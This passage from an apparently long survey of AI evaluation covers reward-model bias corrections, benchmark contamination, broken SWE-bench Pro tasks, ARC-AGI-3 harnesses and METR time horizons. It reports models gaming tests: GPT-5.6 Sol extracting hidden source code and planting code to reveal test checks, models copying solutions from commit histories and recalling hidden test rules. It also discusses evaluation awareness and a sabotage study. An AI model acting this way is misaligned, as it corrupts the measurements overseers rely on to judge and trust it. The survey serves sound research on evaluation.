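| Rises | R0, successful mitigation | R0cont, contaminated success |
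| Stays the same | R3, silent non-op | R1, neutral bias substitution |
| Falls | R2, overcorrection | R1, harmful bias substitution |

R4 means the outcome depends on the audit data. In one simulation, the same correction method produced a contaminated success with one set of audit data and harmful substitution with another. The two sets differed only in the average value of the corrected feature.

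Some of the labels are misleading. A shift in either direction counts, so a length correction that also made a chatbot less sycophantic would be labeled a "contaminated" success. The table also leaves out length itself. If answers became shorter and nothing else changed, the correction would be labeled a "silent non-op", even though many users would welcome the shorter answers.

### Two biases and a limited budget

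RLHF normally limits how far the chatbot can move from its starting point. It maximises

average score − β × distance from the starting model,

where the distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ, and β is the price of moving.

This example puts simple numbers into the mathematical model used by Lamparth and colleagues. The score is 2 × length + 1 × confidence + 2 × quality, with each feature measured in standard deviations from the starting model's average. Length and confidence are spurious. The correction removes the length term, and the table shows how far training moves each feature's average.

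| Features in the starting model's answers | Training | Length | Confidence | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrelated | Original score | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Uncorrelated | Corrected, same price | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Uncorrelated | Corrected, same budget | 0 | 1.34 | 2.68 |
| Correlated | Original score | 2.5 | 0 | 3 |
| Correlated | Corrected, same price | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
| Correlated | Corrected, same budget | 0.74 | 1.48 | 2.97 |

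If the features are uncorrelated and the penalty for movement stays the same, the chatbot stops writing longer answers and nothing else changes. If the total amount of movement is fixed instead, the movement that went into length shifts to the other two features, and both confidence and quality rise. A fixed total is often realistic because many developers divide the scores by their standard deviation during training, so removing one term gives the others more weight.

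In the last three rows, length has a correlation of −0.5 with confidence and 0.5 with quality, because hedging and useful detail both take words. Training on the original score lengthened the answers, and the extra hedging cancelled out the reward for sounding confident. Without the length term, this offset disappears, and confidence rises from 0 to 1. Quality falls from 3 to 2 with the same penalty, but hardly at all with the same budget. An evaluator who held only the penalty constant might therefore blame substitution for a loss that came mostly from weaker training.

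If training applies a fixed penalty per unit of movement away from the starting model, correcting the score for length does not push the model toward other spurious features, provided those features are uncorrelated with length in the starting model's answers. If training instead limits the total movement, the score must also give those features no weight, so that all the movement freed by the correction goes into quality. In either case, the correction has no effect if the original score did not depend on length.

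### A length penalty that raised confidence

Lamparth and colleagues also tested this on a real chatbot. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, against a reward model from the Skywork series. They subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points from the reward for every 100 tokens, and ran each version with four random seeds.

| Measure | No penalty | Heaviest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
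| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Chance that a correct answer has higher stated confidence than a wrong one (AUROC) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA, with free-form answers | 0.56 | 0.41 |

Accuracy on the multiple-choice test MMLU did not change. Training without the penalty left confidence and TriviaQA accuracy at the starting model's level, so the penalty caused the changes in both. Lamparth and colleagues classify the result as harmful bias substitution.

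The small rise in confidence probably does not explain the large drop in accuracy. Shorter answers may have left out reasoning or facts that the chatbot needed, which would be ordinary overcorrection alongside a shift in confidence. The R1 label does not require one to have caused the other. The experiment also used only one chatbot and one reward model, and it applied a fixed penalty rather than one estimated from the reward model's bias.

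They suggest that a developer can find out why a correction has reduced quality by trying weaker versions of it. If a weaker version improves quality, the full correction was too strong. Otherwise, length was probably contributing to quality, as the rounds of checking did in the earlier example of two coding models.

It is also hard to predict which bias will grow. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 responses from eight models to Reddit posts in which other users had judged the poster to be in the wrong. Responses that sided with the poster were 124.5 characters shorter on average, after controlling for model and prompt. This suggests that a length penalty could encourage sycophancy, but sycophancy did not change significantly in the training experiment.

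### Corrections that reverse the bias

A correction can also pass a test for length bias while making the bias worse. The regression in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* pools answers to many prompts, but the chatbot learns from comparisons between answers to the same prompt. For example, a reward model might score four answers without any length bias, but one prompt might be harder and need longer answers.

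| Prompt | Length in words | Original score | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 100 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Easy | 200 | 1 | −0.6 |
| Hard | 300 | 3 | 0.6 |
| Hard | 400 | 3 | −0.2 |

A straight line fitted to all four original scores rises by 0.8 points per 100 words. Subtracting this line from the scores brings the overall correlation between length and score to zero, but the shorter answer to each prompt then scores 0.8 points higher than the longer one.

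Lamparth and colleagues found this pattern when they applied the correction to five reward models. On AlpacaEval's instructions, the average size of the overall correlation fell from 0.316 to 0.037. But within prompts, the four strongest models favoured shorter answers after the correction, and three of them had a larger bias than before. On GSM8K's maths problems, all five favoured longer answers after the correction, and the four strongest did so more than before.

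They then had a chatbot write several answers to each prompt and used the reward model to choose one. The length-controlled win rate fell in two of the cases they tested and rose in two others, and accuracy on GSM8K fell by 3.6 points in one case.

Developers can also overcorrect when they choose the training data. According to Lamparth and colleagues, Daniel Fein and others found in 2026 that some leading reward models favoured short answers after their developers selected the data to reduce length bias. Those models were worse at preferring a long, correct solution to a mathematics problem over a short, wrong one.

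### Why a benchmark score cannot rule substitution out

Benchmarks such as RewardBench score reward models on a fixed set of answers, usually written by other models. But the effect of a correction depends on which features tend to occur together in the answers of the chatbot that developers train with the reward model. Lamparth and colleagues prove that the same benchmark results can therefore lead to very different outcomes.

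The proof uses a score that adds length, confidence and quality with equal weights. Only the starting chatbot changes, while the reward model, the correction and the benchmark stay the same. The table uses β = 1.

| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | R0 |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | R0cont |
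| 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.5 | −0.1 | R1 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | R2 |

An evaluator could not distinguish these cases by any calculation on the benchmark's answers, even knowing the true quality of every answer. Confidence falls in both cases where it shifts, so these examples do not show one bias growing as another shrinks. They would if the correlation between length and confidence were negative, and the argument would still hold.

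The proof has an exception when the benchmark consists of the starting chatbot's own answers. An evaluator who knows β can then estimate the result of training by giving high-scoring answers more weight, but the estimate is unreliable when training leads to answers that the starting chatbot rarely gives.

Ranking tests also don't measure the scale of the scores. Doubling every score leaves the ranking unchanged but has the same effect on training as halving β, so the chatbot moves further from its starting point. A correction usually changes the spread of the scores, so it can alter the strength of training without changing the result of a ranking test.

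An evaluator can identify the outcome by measuring how true quality and every other listed feature change after training. Lamparth and colleagues recommend a short training run, or choosing the best of several answers, with at least two different starting chatbots. The evaluator should track at least length, confidence and sycophancy. None of the 30 papers on bias correction that they reviewed reports enough to establish a clean success. Twelve show that quality improved after optimisation but do not measure the other features, and five have a setting in which quality fell. Even a complete test covers only the listed features, so a chatbot could still exploit a bias that nobody measured, just as a concept probe can rely on a nuisance factor that nobody has identified.

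### Separating relevant from irrelevant features

One response is to build a reward model that ignores irrelevant features without needing a list of them. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, propose CausalRM, which splits the model's internal representation of an answer into two parts and calculates the score from only one of them. Training combines four goals:

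1. The scoring part should predict people's preferences.
2. It should keep as little other information as possible.
3. The second part should not help predict preferences. A separate predictor tries to use it for this, and training changes the representation to make that predictor fail.
4. The two parts together should allow the model to reconstruct the original representation, so that neither becomes empty.

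Yang and colleagues trained reward models for mathematics and open-ended dialogue, then used them in RLHF. They report more accurate reward models and better chatbots than earlier methods produced, including on datasets that differed from the training data. They also report that the scores depended less on length and sycophancy.

The design does not guarantee this last result. If the people who compared the answers preferred long ones, length helps predict their choices, so training favors keeping it in the scoring part. Removing predictive information from the second part could also push length into the scoring part. Showing that CausalRM reduces a particular bias therefore requires testing for that bias. Yang and colleagues chose length and sycophancy in advance, so their tests do not show whether RLHF with CausalRM would increase something else, such as confidence.

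### Training against the worst case

A developer can also accept that the reward model has unknown errors and train the chatbot cautiously. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, assume only that the proxy has a correlation of r with the true reward on the starting model's behaviour. Their method, Max-Min, trains the model to do as well as possible under the worst of the many possible true rewards that fit this assumption.

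This worst case has an exact formula. Let G be the gain in the proxy, in standard deviations. Let χ² be a measure of how much behaviour has changed, which is never smaller than G². Then

guaranteed improvement = r × G − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − G²).

Suppose r is 0.6 and two models each raise the proxy by one standard deviation. If χ² is 1 for the first model, its true reward improves by at least 0.6 standard deviations. If χ² is 2 for the second, the lower bound falls to −0.2 standard deviations, so it might be worse than the starting model. The second model's behaviour has changed in ways that the proxy gain doesn't account for, and those changes might lower the true reward.

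Liu and colleagues tested the method on traffic control, pandemic policy, glucose monitoring, a simple tomato-watering game and RLHF. In the RLHF test, a reward model with 70 million parameters served as the proxy and one with 8 billion as the true reward. Max-Min had better worst-case results than ORPO, an earlier method that penalises changes in behaviour without considering the worst case. This is expected, because Max-Min optimises worst-case performance. On the true reward, it did only about as well as the other methods.

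The guarantee also depends on the correlation r, which developers usually do not know. Liu and colleagues tried several values of r and kept the one with the best worst-case result. The values they kept ranged from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for glucose monitoring. If the real correlation is lower than the chosen value, the guarantee does not hold.

Unlike Yang and colleagues, they tested features that were missing from training. In the pandemic simulation, for example, the true reward included political costs, which the proxy left out. Max-Min's worst-case performance hardly changed when the true reward included such features. A variant that assumes the true reward is a weighted sum of known features did worse, presumably because its list of features was incomplete. The RLHF experiment did not test this, because the proxy and the true reward were each a single score from a reward model. The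 method has handled missing features in simulations, but nobody has shown that it would have prevented the rise in confidence that followed the length penalty.

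## Benchmarks protected against leaked answers

The biases of reward models matter less when a benchmark has fixed correct answers, because a wrong answer is wrong however long it is or confident it sounds. But a model can give the right answer because the question was in its training data.

Contamination occurs when a model's training data includes test items or close equivalents of them. It often happens by accident, because developers collect training text from the web, where people post benchmark questions and discuss the solutions. It is a nuisance factor when measuring how a model handles new problems.

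Evaluators can keep their questions private, write new ones, or alter known ones and check whether the score drops. None of these fully protects a benchmark. To test a model that runs only on its developer's servers, an evaluator has to send the private questions there. New questions protect a benchmark only for a short time. Kimi-K3.1-Pro's drop of nearly 16 points on altered programming tasks suggests overfitting, but an altered task can also be harder. Developers also search their training data for copies of test questions and delete them.

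### Training on equivalent questions

Deleting copies of test questions from the training data leaves in questions that are the same in substance. Suppose a test asks how many apples Tom has if he starts with 3 and buys 4. A model trained on the same sum about Ana's pencils has already practised the question, even though the two texts share few words.

Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, call this soft contamination. They count a training example as equivalent to a test item if learning to solve the example is enough to solve the item. They searched the training data that Ai2 publishes for Olmo 3, covering a 1% sample of the pretraining text and all of the later training data. A program found the training texts closest in meaning to each test item, and language models judged whether they were equivalent. They found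 at least one equivalent for every task in the programming benchmark MBPP and for 75.9% of the competition programming problems in CodeForces.

These figures depend on how often the judges were wrong. In a check of 190 pairs, the first judge accepted up to 5.5% of the pairs that were not equivalent. With at least 100 candidates per item, even a much lower error rate would give many items a false match. A second judge rechecked the accepted pairs, which should have removed some of the false matches. A safer figure for CodeForces is 28.4%, the share of problems whose closest match was an equivalent. The MBPP result is solid, since about 40% of the closest texts were equivalents, but it is not surprising. One MBPP task, for example, asks for a function that flattens a nested list, which any large collection of Python code contains.

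Standard filters removed few of these equivalents. OpenAI's method for GPT-4, which looks for matching strings of 50 characters, removed the most, but only 6.5% of the CodeForces equivalents and 0.3% of the MBPP ones. All the filters together removed 10.9% and 0.6%. Exact copies of at least 49.5% of ZebraLogic's test puzzles had also got through into the training data for Olmo 3, an error its developers have since fixed.

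### Scores on seen and unseen items

Spiesberger and colleagues measured the effect on scores using MBPP, ZebraLogic and MuSR, which consists of reasoning problems set in short stories. They split each benchmark in half, trained Olmo 3 on copies or equivalents of the items in one half, and tested it on both halves and on a related benchmark.

| Benchmark | Training examples | Seen half | Unseen half | Related benchmark |
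|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR | None | | 66.0% | 28.3% |
| MuSR | Exact copies | 87.9% | 87.3% | 27.7% |
| MuSR | Equivalents | 87.5% | 87.9% | 29.8% |
| ZebraLogic | None | | 36.9% | 50.1% |
| ZebraLogic | Exact copies | 48.4% | 43.4% | 49.5% |
| ZebraLogic | Equivalents | 39.2% | 36.2% | 49.3% |
| MBPP | None | | 46.4% | 55.3% |
| MBPP | Exact copies | 63.0% | 48.8% | 49.2% |
| MBPP | Equivalents | 55.1% | 53.6% | 67.0% |

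(They tried several kinds of equivalents for MuSR and ZebraLogic, and the table shows one of each.)

Training on either copies or equivalents of half the MuSR questions raised the score on the other half by more than 20 points. Training on texts that were close in meaning but not equivalent hardly changed that score. However, the copies and equivalents came with worked solutions by Claude Opus 4.5, a much stronger model, so part of the gain may come from imitating Claude's reasoning.

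Spiesberger and colleagues call a gain shallow if it reaches the unseen half but not related benchmarks. The evidence that the gains are shallow is weaker. Olmo 3 scored 28% on the benchmark related to MuSR, where guessing gives about 24%, so that test may have been too hard to show improvement. On MBPP, the equivalents raised the score on the related benchmark by nearly 12 points, which looks like ordinary learning. The ZebraLogic results are hard to interpret because Olmo 3 had already trained on about half of the puzzles.

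They also tried fewer equivalents, mixing four for each of the 125 MuSR items in the seen half into a set of 10,000 training examples. This matches the rate they had estimated for MBPP. After ten passes through the data, three models scored 10 to 11 points higher on the unseen half than copies trained without the equivalents. For Olmo 3, part of the gap arose because the copy trained without equivalents got worse, falling from 57.4% to 51.0% between the fifth pass and the tenth. The rate is also realistic only for a benchmark like MBPP, since the search found no natural equivalents of MuSR problems in Olmo 3's data.

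If these results hold more widely, passing an exact-match filter is weak evidence that training data are clean. Comparing a model's scores on seen and held-out items can reveal memorised answers, but it can miss other contamination. After training on copies of MBPP tasks, Olmo 3 scored 14 points higher on the seen half. But scores on both halves of MuSR rose together, so the comparison would have found nothing.

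Spiesberger and colleagues recommend also reporting a second benchmark that tests the same ability and on which the model scores well above chance. If only the score on the first benchmark rises, the gain is probably shallow. The rise on the unseen half also resembles the effect of task familiarity, so giving every model the same practice might remove much of that rise.

### Recall of hidden tests

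Benchmarks usually hide the tests that check a coding agent's work, but this gives no protection if the tests are in the training data. The preprint *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports signs of this in Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks for agents. While working, Kimi-K3.1-Pro stated possible hidden rules that it had not been given. It did so on nine of 63 tasks, and its predecessor, Kimi-K3, did so on one. When the researchers prompted the models to list their instructions, the newer one included such rules on 34 of 66 tasks and the older one on six.

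In one task, the model had to harmonise a melody for four voices in the style of Bach. It listed the exact range of notes that the hidden test allows for each voice. A musician could perhaps guess these ranges, and a language model counted the nine cases, so some of them may not be recall. The preprint describes an audit by Schaeffer and Räuker that gives better evidence of recall. When they edited a task to contradict a hidden rule, Kimi K3.1 kept following the old rule.

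The preprint's evidence on base models is more direct. After answering one question from HumanEval, ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base wrote out the next four problems in order with their solutions, including a spelling mistake from the original. It reproduced 96.3% of HumanEval and 80.1% of GSM8K. Counting every reproduced item as wrong lowered its average over 20 benchmarks from 85.2 to 68.6 and moved it from first to last among four models. This correction is harsh because a model may be able to solve a problem it has also memorised. It also misses soft contamination because it counts only exact matches.

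### Broken tasks in SWE-bench Pro

In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* described that benchmark as increasingly contaminated and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. According to the Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, the newer benchmark comes from Scale AI and covers four programming languages instead of one. Its tasks are feature changes from the histories of real software projects. Some of these projects are private, so their code should not be in outside developers' training data. But the best-known scores are for the public set of 731 tasks, which anyone can read.

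Frontier models' scores on the public set rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reported an audit of these tasks. An automatic filter flagged 286 as suspicious, and OpenAI had them reviewed in two ways. AI agents investigated each one and a researcher made the final decision, which gave 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the set. Separately, five software engineers reviewed each task, and this gave 249, or 34.1%. OpenAI puts the share at about 30% and has withdrawn its recommendation. The faults were of four kinds:

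- Some tests demand details that the instructions don't mention, so they reject working solutions.
- Some instructions leave out requirements that the tests enforce.
- Some tests check too little, so unfinished work passes.
- Some instructions point towards the wrong behaviour.

OpenAI reviewed only the flagged tasks, so it may have missed faults in the other 445. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a separate audit of the whole set that found 15% to 24% of the tasks were unsolvable.

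A model that scores 80.3% passes about 587 tasks. The engineers judged only 482 to be sound, so the model must pass at least 105 broken ones. For 9.4% of the set, or about 69 tasks, the fault the engineers named most often was that the tests check too little. Even if the model passed all of these, it must also have passed at least 36 tasks where the tests or instructions should have made an honest solution fail. It may have guessed the missing requirements, or it may have seen the original code. Broken tasks can therefore reward contamination, since a test that demands a particular function name, for example, is much easier to pass for a model that remembers the name.

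Some of the rise in the score comes from sound tasks. Models passed about 417 more tasks than before, so even if they went from passing none of the 249 broken tasks to passing all of them, at least 168 of the extra passes were on sound tasks.

Answers can also leak during the test itself. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark. The company had found that some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories, which record every past change to the code.

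### Private games in ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small games on a grid of coloured squares. The player gets no instructions and has to work out both the rules and the goal. For each level, the score is roughly

(actions a typical good human player needs / actions the model needs)²,

so a model that takes twice as many actions as the human gets 25%. The ARC Prize Foundation (2026), in *ARC-AGI-3*, reports that people can solve every game and that the best model at the release in March scored 0.5%.

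Of the 135 games, 25 are public. Another 55 are semi-private, which means the foundation uses them to test models on companies' servers and accepts a small risk of leaks. The last 55 are fully private and reserved for a competition. The private games are harder than the public ones and deliberately unlike them.

The foundation learned this from its earlier benchmarks, ARC-AGI-1 and 2, whose private puzzles resembled the public ones. A developer could have a model generate and solve huge numbers of similar puzzles, then train on them, without seeing a private one. The foundation believes this happened, intentionally or not. As evidence it cites Gemini 3, which used the benchmark's code for colours in its reasoning although the prompt mentioned neither the code nor the benchmark. The unseen half of MuSR has the same weakness, and making the private games different from the public ones is a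 sensible response to it.

High scores on the public games therefore mean little. The foundation has published a program that scores 100% on them by replaying human moves. In *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026), some coding agents scored close to the maximum on the 25 public games. The paper limits this finding to those games because two of the models were released after the games were.

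### Two harnesses and two scores

Both of GPT-6 Astra's scores are for the semi-private games. They differ because of the harness, the program that shows the model each new screen, passes its moves to the game and controls what the model can remember.

OpenAI had complained in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), that the official harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. The model could still see recent moves and its own short notes, but it had to work out the game again each turn. OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the deletions with compaction, which summarises a conversation that has grown too long. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text as before.

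In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported results for both the Standard and Provider Adapter harnesses. The Standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also keeps the model's hidden reasoning and uses compaction.

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
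| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The headline figures are the best of six settings in each column. When both columns use the same setting, the gap is still at least 36 points, so choosing the best setting explains almost none of it. The better run also cost less, about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

On the Standard harness, Astra did better with no reasoning than with a little. This may be because a model without private reasoning has to reason in its notes, which the harness keeps. If so, the Standard score depends partly on how a model takes notes.

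ARC Prize says the Standard harness is for comparing models from different companies under the same conditions, while the Provider Adapter harness shows how well a model does with the memory features its developer built for it. ARC Prize believes a truly general AI should be able to cope with the Standard conditions. The 99.9% is the relevant score for what Astra can do in a product that uses its developer's memory features. Comparing Astra with a rival requires either Standard scores for both models or a score for each model with its own company's adapter, and the second comparison also reflects the quality of the adapters.

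Identical conditions can still favor some models. A harness that deletes private reasoning does the most harm to models trained to rely on it. This effect is a nuisance factor for an evaluator who wants to measure how well models learn new games, and the Standard harness does not remove it.

The most widely shared comparison mixed scores from two harnesses. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that news reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, but Sol's score came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on that harness, still eight times Sol's score.

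The adapter's retained reasoning and compaction contain no strategies for the games, so Astra's gain from them is more likely to carry over to other long tasks than a gain from a harness built for particular games. Before the release, researchers built harnesses while looking at three public games, and the foundation tried them on the rest. One harness raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another.

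A near-perfect score on games that have passed through companies' servers could be due to leaks. The drop on the Standard harness is some evidence against memorised solutions, since a model that had memorised them would have less need to retain its reasoning. Testing Astra on the 55 fully private games would be a stronger check, but would require sending those games to OpenAI's servers too.

### METR's time horizon and its private tasks

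METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, reports how long a task a model can handle. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, define a model's 50% time horizon as the time people typically need for tasks that the model completes half the time. The time is always the human's, however fast the model works. They fit this formula to each model's results:

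probability of success = logistic(β × (log h − log t))

Here t is the time skilled people take on a task, h is the model's time horizon, and β is how quickly its success rate falls as tasks get longer. With logarithms to base 2 and β = 1, a model with a horizon of two hours succeeds on 73% of one-hour tasks and 27% of four-hour tasks.

The original suite had 170 tasks in three groups, and METR protects them to different degrees.

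- The 66 shortest, called SWAA, take people less than a minute each. METR wrote them for this purpose and has not published them.
- The seven tasks in RE-Bench each take about eight hours. They are public, but METR stores the solutions in compressed files so that programs collecting web text will not pick them up.
- The other 97 come mostly from HCAST, a larger collection of software tasks. *Think Fast* (2026) notes that METR has released 11 of HCAST's 78 families of tasks. For some of the rest, the problem or its solution was already online.

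A METR researcher, replying to *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, said that 32 of the 170 tasks counted as fully private, not including SWAA. Using only those 32 would have made the margin of error on the trend about seven times larger, partly because models from before GPT-4 fail them all. The post points out that METR cannot be sure even these are private, because the contributor wrote one of them and could have published the idea elsewhere without METR knowing.

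In January, METR (2026) enlarged the suite to 228 tasks. Only 31 of them take people eight hours or more, and the human times for 26 of those are estimates. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it* reports that just five take 16 hours or more. METR considers horizons above 16 hours unreliable.

### Three ways to count cheating

Keeping tasks private doesn't stop a model from finding the answers during the test. In June, METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same basic agent program. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In others, it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal what the tests would check.

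If a model honestly solves three of ten long tasks, fails three and cheats on four, the estimate of its time horizon depends on how METR counts the four cheating attempts.

| Treatment of cheating | Success rate in the example | GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 3 of 10 | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 3 of 6 | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
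| Count as success | 7 of 10 | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR usually counts cheating as failure. This underestimates the model's ability if it could have honestly solved some of the tasks it cheated on, but it shows which tasks the model will complete as instructed. Counting cheating as success measures how often the model passes by any means. Passes gained by cheating depend on weaknesses in METR's test environment, so they are a poor guide to how the model will perform elsewhere.

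Leaving out the attempts where the model cheated assumes that it would have done as well on those tasks as on others of the same length. But a model may cheat mostly when it is stuck, and then the remaining tasks are the easier ones. Leaving the attempts out also left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the interval is so wide.

METR does not consider any of the three figures robust. It judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other models, partly from the long-term trend and partly from other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. (OpenAI also had the right to review the post before publication, though METR says that this did not change its conclusions.)

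Even the lowest estimate depends on detecting cheating, because undetected cheating counts as success. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, language models, keyword searches and people flag suspicious runs, which several reviewers then check. How much a model cheats can also depend on the wording of the task, so a clearer warning might change its score without changing its ability.

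### Recognising a test

A model may recognise a task as a test even if the task is private, new and free of bugs. This is called evaluation awareness. It matters most in evaluations of behaviour, because a model may behave better on what it identifies as a test than in ordinary use.

In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute studied whether models would sabotage AI safety research. They compared three sets of transcripts to separate suspicion caused by an unusual task from suspicion caused by an environment that looks fake, for example because a simulated user behaves strangely.

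| | Ordinary tasks | Opportunities for sabotage |
|---|---|---|
| Real use | Logs of the institute's own work with Claude Code, a programming assistant | None |
| Simulation | The same tasks, summarised and run again | Invented research projects |

The two sets of ordinary tasks differ in their environment but not in what the user wants. If a model can tell them apart, something in the simulation reveals that it isn't real. The two simulated sets share an environment, so any extra suspicion about the second set comes from its tasks.

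Souly and colleagues based the simulation on Petri, an open-source tool in which one language model plays the user of another and simulates the results of that model's actions. They made it more realistic by copying Claude Code's tools and the way it manages long conversations. Models shown a real transcript beside a simulated one with an ordinary task could hardly tell which was the test. The best, a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, was right 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. All the real transcripts came from one institute and one model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the simulation may be easier to spot beside transcripts of other kinds of use.

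The models could still identify the sabotage scenarios, and their explanations often mentioned that the situation was unusually sensitive. Souly and colleagues think this may be unavoidable, because the risks they test for arise mainly in work that models don't yet do. They argue that it does little harm if the same tasks would raise the same suspicion in real use. The test would then show how a suspicious model behaves in real use too. But a model that gets used to such work might stop suspecting a test and behave differently.

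Souly and colleagues also counted how often models said, unprompted, that they might be in a test. With reasoning on, the early Opus 4.5 did so in 17.1% of cases and Sonnet 4.5 in 36.3%. GPT-5 never did, but the institute could not read its reasoning. This count is a proxy, since a model can suspect a test without saying so. The simulation can also restart a conversation from an earlier point when the model voices suspicion, which could favour versions of the conversation in which the model keeps quiet. They expect this effect to be small for now.

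Souly and colleagues found no sabotage by any of the four models, though a model might hold back until it was confident that nobody was watching. The four models date from 2025, and the researchers expect more capable ones to recognise tests more easily. METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol fits this expectation, since it describes the model reasoning substantially about the test environment. METR adds that it might become more worried if later models show much less misbehaviour, because they may have learned to avoid detection.

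## Scoring rules for developers who respond to the score

Keeping tasks private protects a score only until developers learn the tasks. An evaluator can instead choose a scoring rule that still works when developers respond to the score. Economists have studied this problem in settings involving websites, borrowers and students. In *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, Frankel and Kartik (2021) ask how much weight a decision-maker should give to data that the people affected by the decision can manipulate.

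### Data that people can manipulate

Suppose a search engine rates websites. A website's natural action, η, is what the search engine would measure if nobody tried to influence it, and here it equals the site's true relevance. Its gaming ability, γ, is how readily its owner can raise the measurement when there is a reason to. The search engine sees only the measurement, x, and calculates

rating = β × x + constant.

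The more the rating depends on x, the more an owner gains by raising x. In a simple version of the model,

x = η + βγ.

The search engine wants each rating to be close to η, and its loss is the average squared difference between the two. Suppose η and γ are independent and each has a variance of 1. The constant can cancel the average amount of gaming, so only differences between sites cause errors. The loss is then

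loss = (1 − β)² + β⁴.

The first term is the loss from giving the data too little weight, and the second is the loss from gaming. Frankel and Kartik also divide the total loss differently, into the part that occurs because x reveals less about η and the part that occurs because the search engine doesn't make the best use of x.

| Weight β | How the search engine chooses it | Loss of information | Loss from poor use of x | Total loss |
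|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Ignores the data | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.59 | Commits to the best weight | 0.26 | 0.03 | 0.29 |
| 0.68 | Repeats a regression until the weight stops changing | 0.32 | 0 | 0.32 |
| 1 | Runs a regression on data from before any gaming | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 |

Before any gaming, x equals η exactly, so a regression gives x a weight of 1. Once owners respond to that weight, the ratings are no better than if the search engine had ignored the data.

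### Why a regression gives the data too much weight

A regression of η on x gives a weight of 1 / (1 + β²), where β is the weight already in use. At 0.68 the regression gives the same weight back, but this doesn't make 0.68 the best choice, because the regression treats the owners' behaviour as fixed. A slightly lower weight fits the existing data almost as well and gives owners less reason to game, which makes x more informative.

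The search engine has to commit to the lower weight. If it uses 0.59 and then runs a new regression, the fitted weight will be 0.74. Switching to 0.74 would cut the loss to 0.26 at first, but the loss would rise to 0.37 once owners responded. Statisticians often shrink regression weights because they have too little data, but here the lower weight is better even with unlimited data.

Competition makes such a commitment difficult. A bank that gives credit data less weight than the regression does will make worse loans than rivals facing the same borrowers. Frankel and Kartik therefore expect competitive markets to settle at the regression's weight, and suggest that a government might improve on this.

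How far to lower the weight depends on how much gaming ability varies. If all owners gamed equally, the constant would remove the effect and no reduction would be needed. If η and γ are independent, the best weight is never less than about 79% of the weight the regression settles on, however easy gaming is. The advice reverses if the evaluator cares enough about gaming ability itself, as a college might if students who prepare well for tests also do well in its courses. With the numbers above, this happens when γ makes up more than 38% of what the evaluator wants to measure. The advice can also reverse if she values the effort people put into raising x.

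Multiplying every score on a leaderboard by 0.59 would not change the ranking, so it would not discourage gaming by a developer who cares only about rank. The result is more useful when money or access depends on the size of the score, or when an evaluator combines several measures and can give less weight to those that are easier to game. Frankel and Kartik's example is a credit score, which should give more weight to the length of credit history if that is harder to manipulate than current credit use.

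### Choosing tasks at random

Changing the weights does not help with abilities that the evaluator cannot test. In *Strategic Evaluation*, Truong, Wang and colleagues study an evaluator who has tasks for only some of the abilities that matter to society, and a developer who may know about others.

Suppose users care equally about programming, law, medicine and translation, but the evaluator has tasks only for programming and law. If she publishes her tasks, the developer trains for those two abilities. If she keeps them secret and scores the model on one task drawn at random, a developer who thinks all four abilities are equally likely to be tested will train for all four, including the two she cannot test.

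Truong and colleagues prove a limit on how far the resulting model can fall short of the best possible one:

shortfall ≤ 4 × B × D

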